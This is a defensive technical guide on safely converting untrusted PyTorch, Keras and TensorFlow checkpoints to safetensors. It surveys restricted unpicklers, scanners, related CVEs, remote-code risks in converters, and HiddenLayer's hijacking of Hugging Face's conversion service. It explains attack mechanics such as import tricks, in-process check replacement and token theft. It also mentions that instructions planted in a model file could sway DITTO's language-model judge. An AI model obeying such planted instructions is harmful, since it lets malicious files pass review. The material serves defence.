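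pt-loader is a young project. Its developers warn that releases in the 0.1 series may change its behaviour without notice, and the documentation reports no trial on a large collection of models. An organisation that adopts it should stay on one tested version and check every output. Other static parsers need similar caution. The C++ parser in stable-diffusion.cpp doesn't run Python functions either, but a crafted file could still corrupt its memory.

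### When a parser and PyTorch disagree

Writing a complete static parser is difficult because pickle has no official specification. Python includes three parsers: one written in Python, a faster one in C, and the `pickletools` module. *PickleFuzzer* describes a program that generates random but valid pickle programs, gives each to all three parsers, and compares the errors and the final state of the pickle machine. The fuzzer found 14 discrepancies, four of which an attacker could use to get a malicious file past a scanner. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time of publication.

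Such discrepancies are less dangerous for a converter than for a scanner. If a scanner misreads a malicious file and approves it, the file's code runs when someone loads the original. A converter that misreads the file produces the wrong tensors or none, but doesn't run the code. An attacker could still exploit the discrepancies by publishing a checkpoint that behaves well in PyTorch but converts to different weights, so safety tests and benchmarks should use the converted copy.

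Different parsers may also look for the pickle program in different places in the same file. PyTorch, for instance, can find one inside a TAR archive as well as a zip. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files that exploit such differences, and none of the scanners could analyse any of the files. Their scanner, DITTO, avoids the problem by using the framework's own loader to find the pickle program. Just before unpickling starts, DITTO intercepts the program and passes it to an emulator. The emulator builds lists, dictionaries and other simple objects as usual. Instead of executing imports and calls outside PyTorch's allowlist, it replaces each with a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs.

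This method also exposes files that first change Python's extension registry so that an EXT opcode with an innocuous number imports `os.system`. ModelScan read both of Qin and colleagues' test files for this attack but did not detect it in either. A converter that only needs tensors can refuse all EXT opcodes.

DITTO gives the relevant part of the emulator's record to a language model, which judges whether the file is malicious. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 28.7% for PickleScan. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 malicious files. An attacker can also put instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

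DITTO's emulator is more relevant to conversion than its verdict. The emulator took 0.17 of the average 4.2 seconds per file, and a converter could use the same approach to reach tensors in unusual archives, although DITTO doesn't export any. However, this approach requires PyTorch's own file-handling code to process a hostile file. pt-loader avoids this by reading the archive itself, but it accepts fewer files.

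### PyTorch's restricted unpickler

When a script calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`, PyTorch runs the pickle program in its own restricted interpreter. Comments at the top of *_weights_only_unpickler.py* explain the restrictions. When a GLOBAL opcode names a callable, the interpreter looks the name up in a prepared dictionary instead of importing it. The dictionary contains PyTorch's own data types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and the class for model parameters. BUILD works only on tensors, parameters and ordered dictionaries, and APPEND works only on lists.

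The restriction has existed since version 1.13 and has been the default since version 2.6. But according to PyTorch's documentation, the default doesn't apply if the caller passes a `pickle_module` argument, which selects a different unpickler, so a conversion script should set `weights_only=True` explicitly. mikaylagawarecki's *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies* explains that under the new default, state dicts of plain tensors will load as before, whole models will fail to load, and NumPy arrays and special tensor classes will need extra permission.

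Before loading a file, a reviewer can check which callables it uses that are not on the allowlist. According to PyTorch, `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint()` returns the names of all of them. The reviewer can then add a name to the allowlist with `add_safe_globals`, or use `safe_globals` to allow it only within one block of code.

Adding a name to the list is a security decision. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* warns that a file can call any added function and create objects of any added class while it loads. For example, Qin and colleagues found that harmless YOLO models use Python's `getattr` to retrieve a method of the model's detection component. But `getattr` can fetch almost any attribute of an object by name, so allowing it for one YOLO model could also help a hostile file reach functions that are not on the list.

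PyTorch's `torch.storage._load_from_bytes` can also be a poor choice, because the ordinary version loads a second pickle program from bytes inside the first without applying the same restriction. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, part of a library for training large models, includes a replacement that keeps the restriction on. For one kind of saved state, NVIDIA also uses a narrower unpickler that accepts only plain containers, numbers and the basic parts of tensors.

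Developers who write their own restricted unpicklers often make mistakes. *PickleFuzzer* cites an earlier study in which a quarter of the projects examined had insecure restricted unpicklers. An organisation is therefore better off using PyTorch's allowlist. It should permit an additional name only for a single reviewed file, and only after someone has read the source code of the function or class.

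### Policies from a library's source code

PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, replaces these manual decisions with a policy it derives from the source code of the model's library. It starts with the model's class. If a class defines a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function the method returns and examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class it finds until none remain.

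The resulting policy has one list of callables that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may invoke. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and users need to regenerate it only when the library changes. The analysis tool underlying the prototype couldn't read all of Python's syntax, so Kellas and colleagues edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries they tested by hand.

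The analysis can miss callables, because a Python program can attach new attributes to an object after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with a stub object, which raises an error only if something invokes or accesses it. Many checkpoints contain leftover training settings that the finished model never uses, so the stub often does no harm. Twelve models from flair, a text-processing library, loaded successfully this way. Stubs should suit conversion too, since a converter can discard them with everything else that isn't a tensor, but Kellas and colleagues tested only loading and inference.

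The policies allow far more than the models need. The sentence-transformers models used five imports and two invocations, but their policy permitted 1,087 imports and 61 invocations. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they know of no such attack. Qin and colleagues also know of no attack that uses only the callables on PyTorch's list. The lack of known attacks isn't strong evidence of safety, because attackers have had little reason to look for them while so many people load pickle files without restrictions.

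### How loaders and scanners performed

Kellas and colleagues compared the two restricted loaders with two scanners on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it gave the same output as when loaded without restrictions.

| Tool | Malicious files missed | Benign models blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
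| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed malicious files because their lists of dangerous behaviour were incomplete. Of the nine malicious files ModelScan missed, five used callables that were not on its list, and three fetched harmful code through functions such as `numpy.load`. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors four system calls, so it missed files that only read or wrote data. Loading the file also runs any malicious code in it, which makes ModelTracer unsuitable outside a sandbox.

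The restricted loaders' perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the malicious files called functions such as `eval` and `os.system`, which no sensible allowlist would contain. None of the attackers had designed a file to get around these particular lists. Qin and colleagues also found that one of the 84 files was harmless.

The restricted loaders' weakness was rejecting benign models, and this depended almost entirely on the library:

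| Library | Models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 (94.4%) |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 (71.4%) |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 (29.4%) |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 (100%) | 149 (100%) |
| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

`weights_only` loaded either all of a library's models or none, so testing one model is a good guide to whether the rest will load. PickleBall helped a lot with flair and PyAnnote but less with YOLO. Many YOLO files refer to the same class by inconsistent names, such as `models.common.Conv` where the policy has `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. PickleBall did worse than `weights_only` on MeloTTS because two models loaded another pickle file during inference that the policy didn't cover.

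Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes, so the overall rates are a poor guide to checkpoints in general. Their survey of 1,426 pickle-only repositories is a better one. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file used a callable that `weights_only` forbids. The repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The 36 forbidden callables included many from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The 15.4% figure may still overstate the difficulty of conversion, because a repository counted if any of its pickle files failed, and some pickle files hold only training settings.

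### Content disarm and reconstruction

Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, adapt content disarm and reconstruction, a method that organisations already use for email attachments and uploaded documents. It takes every file apart and builds a new one from the parts that its rules allow, without trying to decide whether the file is malicious. For pickle files, they replace the code that handles the REDUCE opcode with a version that checks each function and its arguments against a set of rules. If this version blocks a call, it still tries to load the rest of the file. The output is a clean pickle file or, optionally, a safetensors file.

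The paper reports a 100% disarm rate, based mainly on 61 malicious files from Hugging Face. Two older restricted unpicklers also blocked all 61, so the rate doesn't show that the new method is safer. But the new method loaded something from 9 of the 26 plain pickle files and 10 of the 35 PyTorch files, while the older unpicklers loaded nothing. All three loaded the 129 benign models in the test, so the results don't show how well the new method would work on a benign model with a few forbidden callables, which is where a converter would benefit most from it.

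Staff still need an unpickler to open a disarmed pickle file. If someone replaces that file with a malicious one of the same name, an unrestricted loader will run the new file's code, whereas a safetensors loader would not. Filtering out REDUCE is also not enough, because INST, OBJ, NEWOBJ, BUILD and imports can run code too. An organisation that uses this method should choose the safetensors output and restrict imports.

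### Flaws in weights_only

A restricted loader protects an organisation only if the loader itself has no serious flaws. Researchers have found two ways for an attacker to run code despite `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou discovered the earlier flaw, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the advisory for it.

Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, the memory corruption flaw. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the flaw arose because the unpickler applied the SETITEM and SETITEMS opcodes to objects that weren't dictionaries and didn't check that a storage contained as many elements as the file declared. pt-loader does check the number of elements. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

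Some organisations may not know that they have a vulnerable version. GitHub's record lists the affected package as `pytorch`, but the Python package is called `torch`, so a tool that matches names could miss it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) uses the right name and lists every version up to 2.9.1. Linux distributions can also lag behind. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still showed the packages in two releases as vulnerable.

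Sources differ on whether attackers can already use the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* includes a 30 January 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that records no known exploitation, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024* calls the flaw "fully weaponized". Both could be true if a working exploit exists but nobody has used it in an attack.

In April 2026 the security company Cato Networks disclosed what looked like another flaw. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a file that declares a large tensor but contains very little data. PyTorch reserves only a small block of memory for the tensor, and operations on the tensor can then read and write far beyond the end of that block.

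Cato's flaw is probably the second cause of CVE-2026-24747, because the descriptions match. The dates also fit, since Positive Technologies puts the first publication of CVE-2026-24747 in September 2025 and Cato found its flaw that December. PyTorch's security team closed Cato's report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the official advisory appeared. But no source confirms that the two flaws are the same, and Cherny doesn't say which versions are affected. An organisation can test its own PyTorch version by loading a harmless checkpoint in which one storage is a few bytes too short. `torch.load` should reject it.

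PyTorch's developers have become more cautious about the restriction. In the security policy for version 2.6, they described it as "secure to our knowledge" but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors. In October 2025 they added a description of its limitations to the policy and the documentation. They also recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, and Cherny advises against loading them on any system that holds production credentials.

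An organisation should follow this advice even if it never turns `weights_only` off. The setting blocks the simple attacks used in nearly all known malicious models, but a single memory flaw can give an attacker full control of the process. The restricted loader should therefore run in the isolated conversion worker, on PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. Static extraction should run there too, although a parser written in a language like Rust is more likely to crash on a malformed file than to let an attacker take control.

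### The unsafe fallback

A few lines in a conversion script can cancel all this protection:

```python
try:
    weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
except pickle.UnpicklingError:
    weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)  # unsafe
```

The script falls back to an unrestricted load when the restricted load fails, so that it can handle benign models that need extra callables. But a malicious file usually fails the restricted load too, because it references a forbidden function, and the script then runs it without restriction.

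PyTorch's error message makes this mistake more likely. When a restricted load fails, the message lists two options, the first of which is to retry with `weights_only=False`. It tells users to do this only if they trust the source, but a script can't judge whether a source is trustworthy.

A library can also turn off the `weights_only` restriction. Flair's loading function does this because flair's models need callables that the restriction forbids, so a converter that uses this function runs the pickle program unrestricted even if the converter's own code looks safe. TorchFix, which checks code for common PyTorch problems, can find calls that don't set `weights_only`. Reviewers should also search for `weights_only=False` and `pickle_module`, both in their own scripts and in the libraries those scripts call.

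When the restricted load fails, a safe script stops, records the error and the forbidden callables, and leaves the file in quarantine. A reviewer can then try static extraction or consider permitting a particular callable. If neither works, the file needs a separate procedure designed on the assumption that its code will run.

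## Checkpoints whose conversion has to run code

Few checkpoints need code to run during conversion. A restricted load fails because PyTorch would need a forbidden callable to rebuild the original object, but a converter rarely needs that object. Conversion has to run code only if the tensors an organisation wants, or their names, aren't stored in the file and must be computed.

When code does have to run, the risk depends on who wrote it. It can come from:

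- a trusted library, whose classes and functions restore the saved object
- the checkpoint itself, which may contain source code next to the weights
- the model's repository, as remote code: Python files that a library runs to build or use the model

Users usually have to consent before remote code runs, by setting `trust_remote_code` in the Transformers library or `trust_repo` in PyTorch Hub. Casey and Santos (2026) studied the practice of loading models with remote code on five model-sharing platforms, including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG, and consider it a critical security concern.

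### Whole-object checkpoints

YOLO checkpoints look as if they need the YOLO library, because each contains a complete model object. But the tensors are in the file, and so is nearly everything a converter needs to name them. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The saved state of each module has a dictionary of trained weights (`_parameters`), a dictionary of other tensors such as running averages (`_buffers`), and a dictionary of the modules below it (`_modules`). PyTorch's own `state_dict` method walks down this tree and joins the keys with dots, and a static parser can do the same:

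```
_modules["model"] → _modules["0"] → _modules["conv"] → _parameters["weight"]

model.0.conv.weight
```

A static parser doesn't depend on class names, so the inconsistent class paths that caused most of PickleBall's failures on YOLO models don't affect it.

A class can still change what goes into the state dict. It can override the method that writes its entries, register a hook that renames them, or mark a buffer as non-persistent so that PyTorch leaves it out. The saved state includes the list of non-persistent buffers, but an overridden method is visible only in the library's source code.

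An organisation can check the names without showing the untrusted file to the library. It builds an untrained model of the same architecture from the trusted library and compares the two sets of names and shapes. pt-loader's Python interface returns the extracted tensors as NumPy arrays, so the comparison is short:

```python
expected = {name: tuple(t.shape) for name, t in trusted_model.state_dict().items()}
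found = {name: tuple(a.shape) for name, a in extracted.items()}
assert expected == found
```

If the names differ in a regular way, the converter can rename the tensors with a fixed table. The comparison needs a version of the library that matches the checkpoint. Kellas and colleagues found a PyAnnote model that used a callable from earlier versions of the library. The current version keeps that callable only as an unused placeholder for old files. They generally found it easy, though, to match models with library versions from the models' documentation.

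The other objects in these checkpoints seem to matter little once training is over. Kellas and colleagues ran larger test datasets through the flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 models that PickleBall had loaded, some of which had stubs in place of forbidden callables. The outputs were the same as after an unrestricted load, and no model used a stub.

Scikit-learn models are harder to convert. A parser can read the coefficients of a linear model, which are saved as ordinary arrays named `coef_` and `intercept_`. A pipeline that cleans text, selects features and then applies a forest of decision trees also has arrays, but they are useless without the classes that interpret them. To keep the pipeline as a working object, the organisation has to rebuild it with scikit-learn's classes. An ordinary pickle parser also fails on joblib files, because joblib writes array bytes directly between the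 pickle instructions.

### Pickles that carry their own source code

Some checkpoints contain the code of their own classes. The main examples are the models of StyleGAN3, an NVIDIA image generator. According to *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks (StyleGAN3)* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021), a user needs two helper packages but no source code for the networks, because Python loads the class definitions from the pickle. This keeps old models usable after the library changes.

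A helper module, NVIDIA's *LD3 / torch_utils /persistence.py* (2022), does the work. When Python saves a network, the module stores the full source text of the file that defines the network's class. Loading then goes as follows:

1. A REDUCE opcode calls the function `_reconstruct_persistent_obj` with a dictionary containing the source text, the class name and the object's saved state.
2. The function creates a new Python module with a random name and runs the source text in it with `exec`. It skips this step only if it has already registered a module with identical source.
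3. It takes the class from that module, creates an empty instance and restores the saved state.

This design undermines allowlists. A reviewer who permits `_reconstruct_persistent_obj`, which looks like a harmless library function, also permits any Python code that the file's author put in the dictionary. PickleBall's rules also permit the function, because they permit whatever function a class's `__reduce__` method returns, though Kellas and colleagues did not test StyleGAN. NVIDIA's module also has a hook that lets users edit the source text before it runs. This helps fix incompatibilities but offers little security, since a hostile pickle can call some other function instead.

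By the strict definition, however, converting a StyleGAN3 file doesn't require running code from the file. Its saved state is an ordinary module state, with the same `_parameters`, `_buffers` and `_modules` dictionaries as a YOLO model. A converter can treat the embedded source code as plain text and walk the module tree. By default, the state also includes the arguments originally passed to the class's constructor, which the converter can write to a configuration file for the trusted code that will rebuild the network.

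Karras and colleagues open these files with Python's plain `pickle.load`, not `torch.load`, so the files are not zip archives with separate storages. PyTorch instead puts each storage inside the pickle as a block of bytes, which is itself a small pickle file in the older format, and specifies `torch.storage._load_from_bytes` as the function that opens it. pt-loader can't read files packaged this way. An organisation needs either a parser that handles nested pickles or a restricted unpickler that replaces `_reconstruct_persistent_obj` with a function that returns the dictionary unchanged, and `_load_from_bytes` with a restricted version. The unpickler should run in the isolated worker, like any homemade one.

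Each file contains three networks: the generator `G`, the discriminator `D`, which scores the generator's images during training, and `G_ema`, a moving average of the generator's weights. The published example uses only `G_ema` to generate images, so an organisation that only needs to generate images can discard the other two.

Most people will take an easier route, like the one in a Hugging Face forum post, *Stylegan3 .pkl warning and conversion*. A user had trained a StyleGAN3 model and wanted to get rid of the site's pickle warning. The script loads the pickle without restriction, saves the state dict as safetensors, and builds a new generator from arguments typed in by hand. Loading the pickle this way is reasonable for one's own model, but with a stranger's model it runs any embedded code before the conversion starts. The script's last line saves the whole new generator with `torch.save`,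 which produces another pickle, so the `.pt` file correctly triggers the same warning, which the user complains about.

StyleGAN3's training program exports network pickles at regular intervals, according to NVIDIA's *StyleGAN3 pretrained models*, so models that other people fine-tune with it are also network pickles. Other projects also include the helper module. LD3's repository has a copy, and the documentation for the Python package sketchkit lists the same functions in a bundled copy of an earlier StyleGAN.

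### Weights that code computes

Other checkpoints store data that a function has to process before the model can use it. Whether conversion has to call that function depends on which tensors the organisation wants.

Weight normalisation, a training technique common in speech models, is a simple example. The checkpoint stores a magnitude *g* and a direction *v* instead of the weight *w*, and the model computes:

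```
w = g × v / ‖v‖
```

If *g* is 10 and *v* is (3, 4), the length of *v* is 5 and the weight *w* is 10 × (3, 4) / 5 = (6, 8). The file stores *g* and *v* instead of *w*, and the trusted model code loads those two values, so a converter can copy both unchanged. If the target program needs *w*, the converter can calculate it from *g* and *v*.

PyTorch's packed quantized parameters are similar. Quantization stores weights as small integers, and PyTorch rearranges these into a layout that suits the processor. PyTorch undoes the packing when it saves such a layer, and the restore function packs the weights again on loading. The file therefore has the unpacked integers, along with a scale and a zero point that relate them to real numbers:

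```
real value = scale × (integer − zero point)
```

A static parser that understands quantized tensors can extract their data, including the scale and zero point, without calling the restore function. Safetensors has no type for quantized tensors, so the converter has to write the scale and zero point as separate entries. If a library has its own compressed format and its restore function decodes an opaque block of bytes, someone has to read that function and either call it from the trusted library or write an equivalent.

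Some weights are missing from the file, as in Kellas and colleagues' example of a class that saves only the name of a weights file. The converter should treat that second file as another untrusted checkpoint. It should not follow the path automatically, because the attacker chose the path and could have pointed it to any file on the machine.

VeRA, a method for fine-tuning large models, can produce checkpoints that meet the strict definition. It multiplies small trained vectors by large, fixed random matrices. Hugging Face's PEFT library lets a user leave these matrices out of the checkpoint and keep only the random seed in the configuration. An organisation that wants the complete matrices then has to run code to generate them from the seed. That code comes from PEFT and PyTorch, so the organisation doesn't have to run the publisher's code, but the same seed may produce different matrices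 on a different system.

### TorchScript archives

Loading a TorchScript archive with `torch.jit.load` compiles the code inside it and can run restore methods that the model's author wrote in TorchScript, a restricted subset of Python. `torch.load` can't open these archives with `weights_only=True`, so using it instead doesn't avoid the problem.

An ordinary archive stores its parameters as attributes of the saved modules, much as a whole-object checkpoint does, so a static parser can read them and their names without compiling the source files.

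Some archives have been frozen, an optimisation that turns parameters into constants in the code. The tensors are still in the archive, but they have lost their parameter names, and the compiler may have combined some of them. Running the code wouldn't restore the names. An organisation could work out which constant is which from the source code and the shapes, but it is usually better to ask the publisher for the original checkpoint.

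### Exporters that trace a model

An ONNX exporter normally traces a PyTorch model, which means it runs the model's `forward` method and records each operation. PyTorch's older exporter runs the model on sample inputs. The newer one builds on `torch.export`, which can use fake tensors that have a shape and a data type but no contents.

Fake tensors save memory and arithmetic but don't make tracing safe. Python still executes the `forward` method, including any lines unrelated to tensors. `torch.export` also has a strict mode, which analyses the method's bytecode instead of running it in the usual way. But before either mode can begin, Python has to import the class and construct the model, and a hostile module can run malicious code on import, so exporting a model whose architecture exists only as remote code means running that code.

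Many published models use an architecture that Transformers or another trusted library already implements. An organisation can convert these without running the publisher's code. One program extracts the weights to safetensors, and a second loads them into the trusted library's class and traces the resulting model. Optimum, Hugging Face's export library, partly follows the same principle, since it leaves remote code disabled unless the user passes `--trust-remote-code`.

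Tracing a model can also require more software in the worker than converting its weights does, including compilers, which are undesirable on a machine that handles hostile files. Karras and colleagues note that StyleGAN3 relies heavily on PyTorch extensions that it compiles while running, using NVIDIA's compiler and a C++ compiler.

### Remote code inside converters

llama.cpp's converter for GGUF doesn't trace anything. It looks up the architecture's name in its own list of supported models and uses a fixed table to rename the tensors. An older version, *convert hf to gguf*, read weights either from safetensors or from PyTorch files with `weights_only=True`, so it never needed the publisher's model code for them. However, GGUF files also contain settings and a vocabulary, and remote code can get in through these.

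According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*, conversion uses the Transformers class `AutoConfig` to load the configuration and `AutoTokenizer` to extract the vocabulary. A tokenizer splits text into the units that a language model processes. Both classes can load custom Python code from the repository, so a conversion can run code even when all the repository's weights are in safetensors format.

The configuration step is fairly safe. The converter used to read `config.json` as plain JSON, and the 2025 change *convert : improve model arch handling* switched it to `AutoConfig`. The developers removed `trust_remote_code` from the change before merging it, and if `AutoConfig` fails, the converter falls back to reading the JSON. But omitting the argument is less safe than setting it to `False`, because Transformers may prompt the user to choose whether to run the checkpoint's code.

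The tokenizer is a bigger problem because the converter has to run it. llama.cpp needs the rules that the tokenizer applies before looking up words in the vocabulary. To identify them, the converter tokenizes a test string and compares a hash of the result with a list of known hashes, which llama.cpp's script *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py* helps to maintain. If the publisher wrote a custom tokenizer in Python, this test runs that code.

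The converter now enables remote code for at least one architecture. anavp-nvidia's *Convert* (2026), merged in April, fixes the conversion of NVIDIA's NemotronH models by loading their tokenizer with `trust_remote_code`. Because the setting applies to the tokenizer, storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent remote code from running.

The scripts around the converter have weaker safeguards. llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example* advises developers to verify each converted model against the original, which requires running the original. In late 2025, llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* enabled remote code in the script that runs the original. The stated reason is that some models need custom code and the setting avoids a confirmation prompt. Two months later, llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for embedding scripts* did the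 same for models that turn text into vectors. This may suit a developer who has already studied the model, but in an automated pipeline it removes the only point at which a person would have been asked to approve running the code.

Tutorials also spread the habit of setting `trust_remote_code=True` when it isn't needed. Modular's *read model config* uses it to print the configuration of TinyLlama, which has the standard Llama architecture that Transformers supports without remote code. The same page mentions that anyone can view `config.json` in a browser.

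Whether a converter enables `trust_remote_code` varies by model and changes between releases, so an organisation should search its installed version for that setting. A stronger measure is to remove the remote code before conversion. Repositories declare this code in an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` or `tokenizer_config.json`, and a preparation step can delete these entries and all Python files from a working copy. The worker can also run offline, because `auto_map` can point to code in another repository. Models with standard tokenizers should convert as before. The rest will fail, and a reviewer can decide what to do with them.

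A converter can also avoid Python. *hf2q*, a small project written in Rust, produces GGUF files from `config.json`, the safetensors weights and `tokenizer.json`, which describes the tokenizer as data. It is at version 0.1.5, so its output needs careful checking, but its approach would suit any model whose tokenizer can be described in that file.

### Reading Keras and TensorFlow variables directly

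Python code stored in a Keras model runs only when Keras builds the model, so a converter can avoid running the code by not building the model.

A file with the extension `.keras` is a zip archive. `config.json` describes the layers, and any Python code in a Lambda layer, which applies a function of the author's choice, is there as encoded text. The weights are in a separate HDF5 file, `model.weights.h5`. The `h5py` library can read that file without opening the configuration:

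```python
import io, zipfile
import h5py
from safetensors.numpy import save_file

tensors = {}

def collect(name, item):
    if isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset):
        if item.external or item.is_virtual:
            raise ValueError(f"{name} refers to data stored elsewhere")
        tensors[name] = item[()]

with zipfile.ZipFile("model.keras") as archive:
    data = io.BytesIO(archive.read("model.weights.h5"))

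with h5py.File(data, "r") as weights:
    weights.visititems(collect)

save_file(tensors, "model.safetensors")
```

The check for external and virtual data matters because an HDF5 dataset can take its contents from another file. Without the check, a hostile model could make the converter copy a private file from the worker into the published weights.

Keras numbers the variables in each layer, so a dense layer's weight matrix and bias may appear as `layers/dense/vars/0` and `layers/dense/vars/1`. Someone then has to match these numbers with names by reading `config.json` as plain text and checking the trusted library's source code. The file may also contain the optimizer's variables, which inference doesn't need. In the older `.h5` format, the same method works on the group `model_weights`, which has more descriptive names, such as `kernel:0`. That format stores the layer configuration as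 a text attribute, which `h5py` doesn't interpret.

A TensorFlow SavedModel is a directory with the graph in `saved_model.pb` and the variables in a subdirectory. TensorFlow's checkpoint reader needs only the subdirectory:

```python
import tensorflow as tf

reader = tf.train.load_checkpoint("model/variables/variables")
for name in reader.get_variable_to_shape_map():
    value = reader.get_tensor(name)
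```

Reading the variables directly never loads the graph, so none of its operations can run. The checkpoint reader returns a few entries that aren't weights, such as a text record of the object structure, and the converter has to skip them. Older frozen graphs have no separate variables, but their weights are constants in the graph file, which a Protocol Buffers parser can read as data. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel or ONNX operations, but reading the variables directly is still worthwhile because it is no harder than loading the model.

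Both methods still belong in the isolated worker, because they depend on large parsers written in C or C++.

### Choosing a method

An organisation should start with the least powerful method that could work and move to a stronger one only after someone understands why the first failed. The last column omits the converter's own code and the parsers it uses.

| Checkpoint or task | Least powerful method that works | Whose code runs |
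|---|---|---|
| PyTorch state dict | Static extraction, or the restricted unpickler if the parser can't read the file | Nobody's, or PyTorch's permitted functions |
| Whole PyTorch model, such as YOLO | Static extraction, then a comparison of names with an untrained model | The trusted library's, without access to the file |
| StyleGAN pickle | A parser for nested pickles that keeps the embedded source as text | Nobody's |
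| Weight normalisation or packed quantized parameters | Static extraction of the stored parts | Nobody's |
| Weights generated from a seed | Generate them with the library that defines the method | The trusted library's |
| Opaque data that a custom class decodes | Call the trusted library's decoder or rewrite it; otherwise load the file in the worker | The trusted library's, or the file author's as a last resort |
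| Scikit-learn pipeline | Restricted loading with reviewed classes | The trusted library's |
| TorchScript archive | Static extraction; if it is frozen, ask for the original checkpoint | Nobody's |
| Keras model | Read the HDF5 weights with `h5py` | Nobody's |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Read the variables with the checkpoint reader | Nobody's |
| GGUF conversion, standard tokenizer | Convert a copy without `auto_map` entries or Python files | The trusted library's |
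| GGUF conversion, custom tokenizer | Run the reviewed tokenizer in the worker | The publisher's |
| ONNX export, known architecture | Extract the weights first, then trace the trusted library's class | The trusted library's |
| ONNX export, custom architecture | Trace the reviewed model code in the worker | The publisher's |

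## Isolating the conversion job

A few conversions run code that the file's author wrote, and the rest pass the author's bytes to parsers that may have flaws. The conversion worker should therefore be harmless even if an attacker takes control of it. The argument that a sandbox achieves this has five premises:

1. The code cannot get out, either into the host machine or over the network.
2. Nothing worth stealing is inside.
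3. No state survives to the next job.
4. The output can carry only tensors.
5. A process that the file never touched judges the output.

If all five are true, a hostile file can waste computing time and produce bad weights, but little else.

The safeguards for a conversion job depend on each other. A tensor can hold any numbers, so malicious code could encode a stolen password in the converted weights, which would leak if the organisation published them. Restricting the output to tensors therefore prevents theft only if the worker running the conversion has no access to secrets. Strict checks on the output are also useless if the malicious code can change the program that runs them.

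### The Hugging Face conversion service

In March 2023, an audit by Dahlgren and colleagues gave Hugging Face an early warning about its conversion script, `convert.py`, which called `torch.load` without setting `weights_only=True` (finding TOB-SFTN-8). The auditors describe an attacker who uploads a crafted model and gains control when Hugging Face converts it. They didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, or with what protection, so they left the severity undetermined. They recommended adding a warning to the documentation and, in the long term, either setting `weights_only=True` or deleting the script.

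The confirmation prompt that Hugging Face added in response helps only when a person runs the script from the command line. The hosted service's web application called the conversion function directly, which bypassed the prompt. In later versions of the script, Hugging Face uses the prompt to invite people who don't trust a file to use the hosted service instead, and pressing Enter counts as consent.

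The hosted service ran in a Space, a container on Hugging Face's servers where any user can run code. It downloaded a repository's `pytorch_model.bin` and used an official account, SFconvertbot, to propose the converted file to the owner.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the company's researchers ran their own code on the conversion service in February 2024. They began with a local copy of the service and a version of AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, that printed a word as it loaded. The code ran, but the conversion then failed a check that the old and new files differ in size by no more than 1%. This check ran in the same Python process after the model had loaded, so the researchers had the model replace it with a function that raised no error. The altered model passed on the local copy and then on the live service, which opened a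 proposal as usual.

The bot's access token was in an environment variable that the model's code could read. The researchers tested whether the code could also send data out by having it contact their server, and the request arrived. An attacker could have stolen the token this way and then proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

The researchers tested persistence only in a replica, a Space they built with similar software. They replaced one of its functions, and the replacement was still active after they reloaded the page. In the real service, an attacker could have replaced the function that saves safetensors files and altered every later conversion, probably until the application restarted.

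| Premise | What HiddenLayer found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The code cannot get out | The service could reach outside servers; nobody tried to escape into the host | False for the network, untested for the host |
| Nothing worth stealing is inside | The bot's token, and the tokens of users converting private models | False |
| No state survives | One application handled successive jobs, and a change persisted in the replica | Probably false |
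| The output can carry only tensors | The normal output was a safetensors file, but the token allowed other changes to repositories | False once the code had the token |
| An untouched process judges the output | The checks ran in the process that had loaded the file | False |

HiddenLayer's researchers stopped once they had confirmed the problem, and they informed Hugging Face before publishing. They did not leak the token or take malicious action on Hugging Face's systems. They raised the possibility that someone else had abused the service but had no evidence of it.

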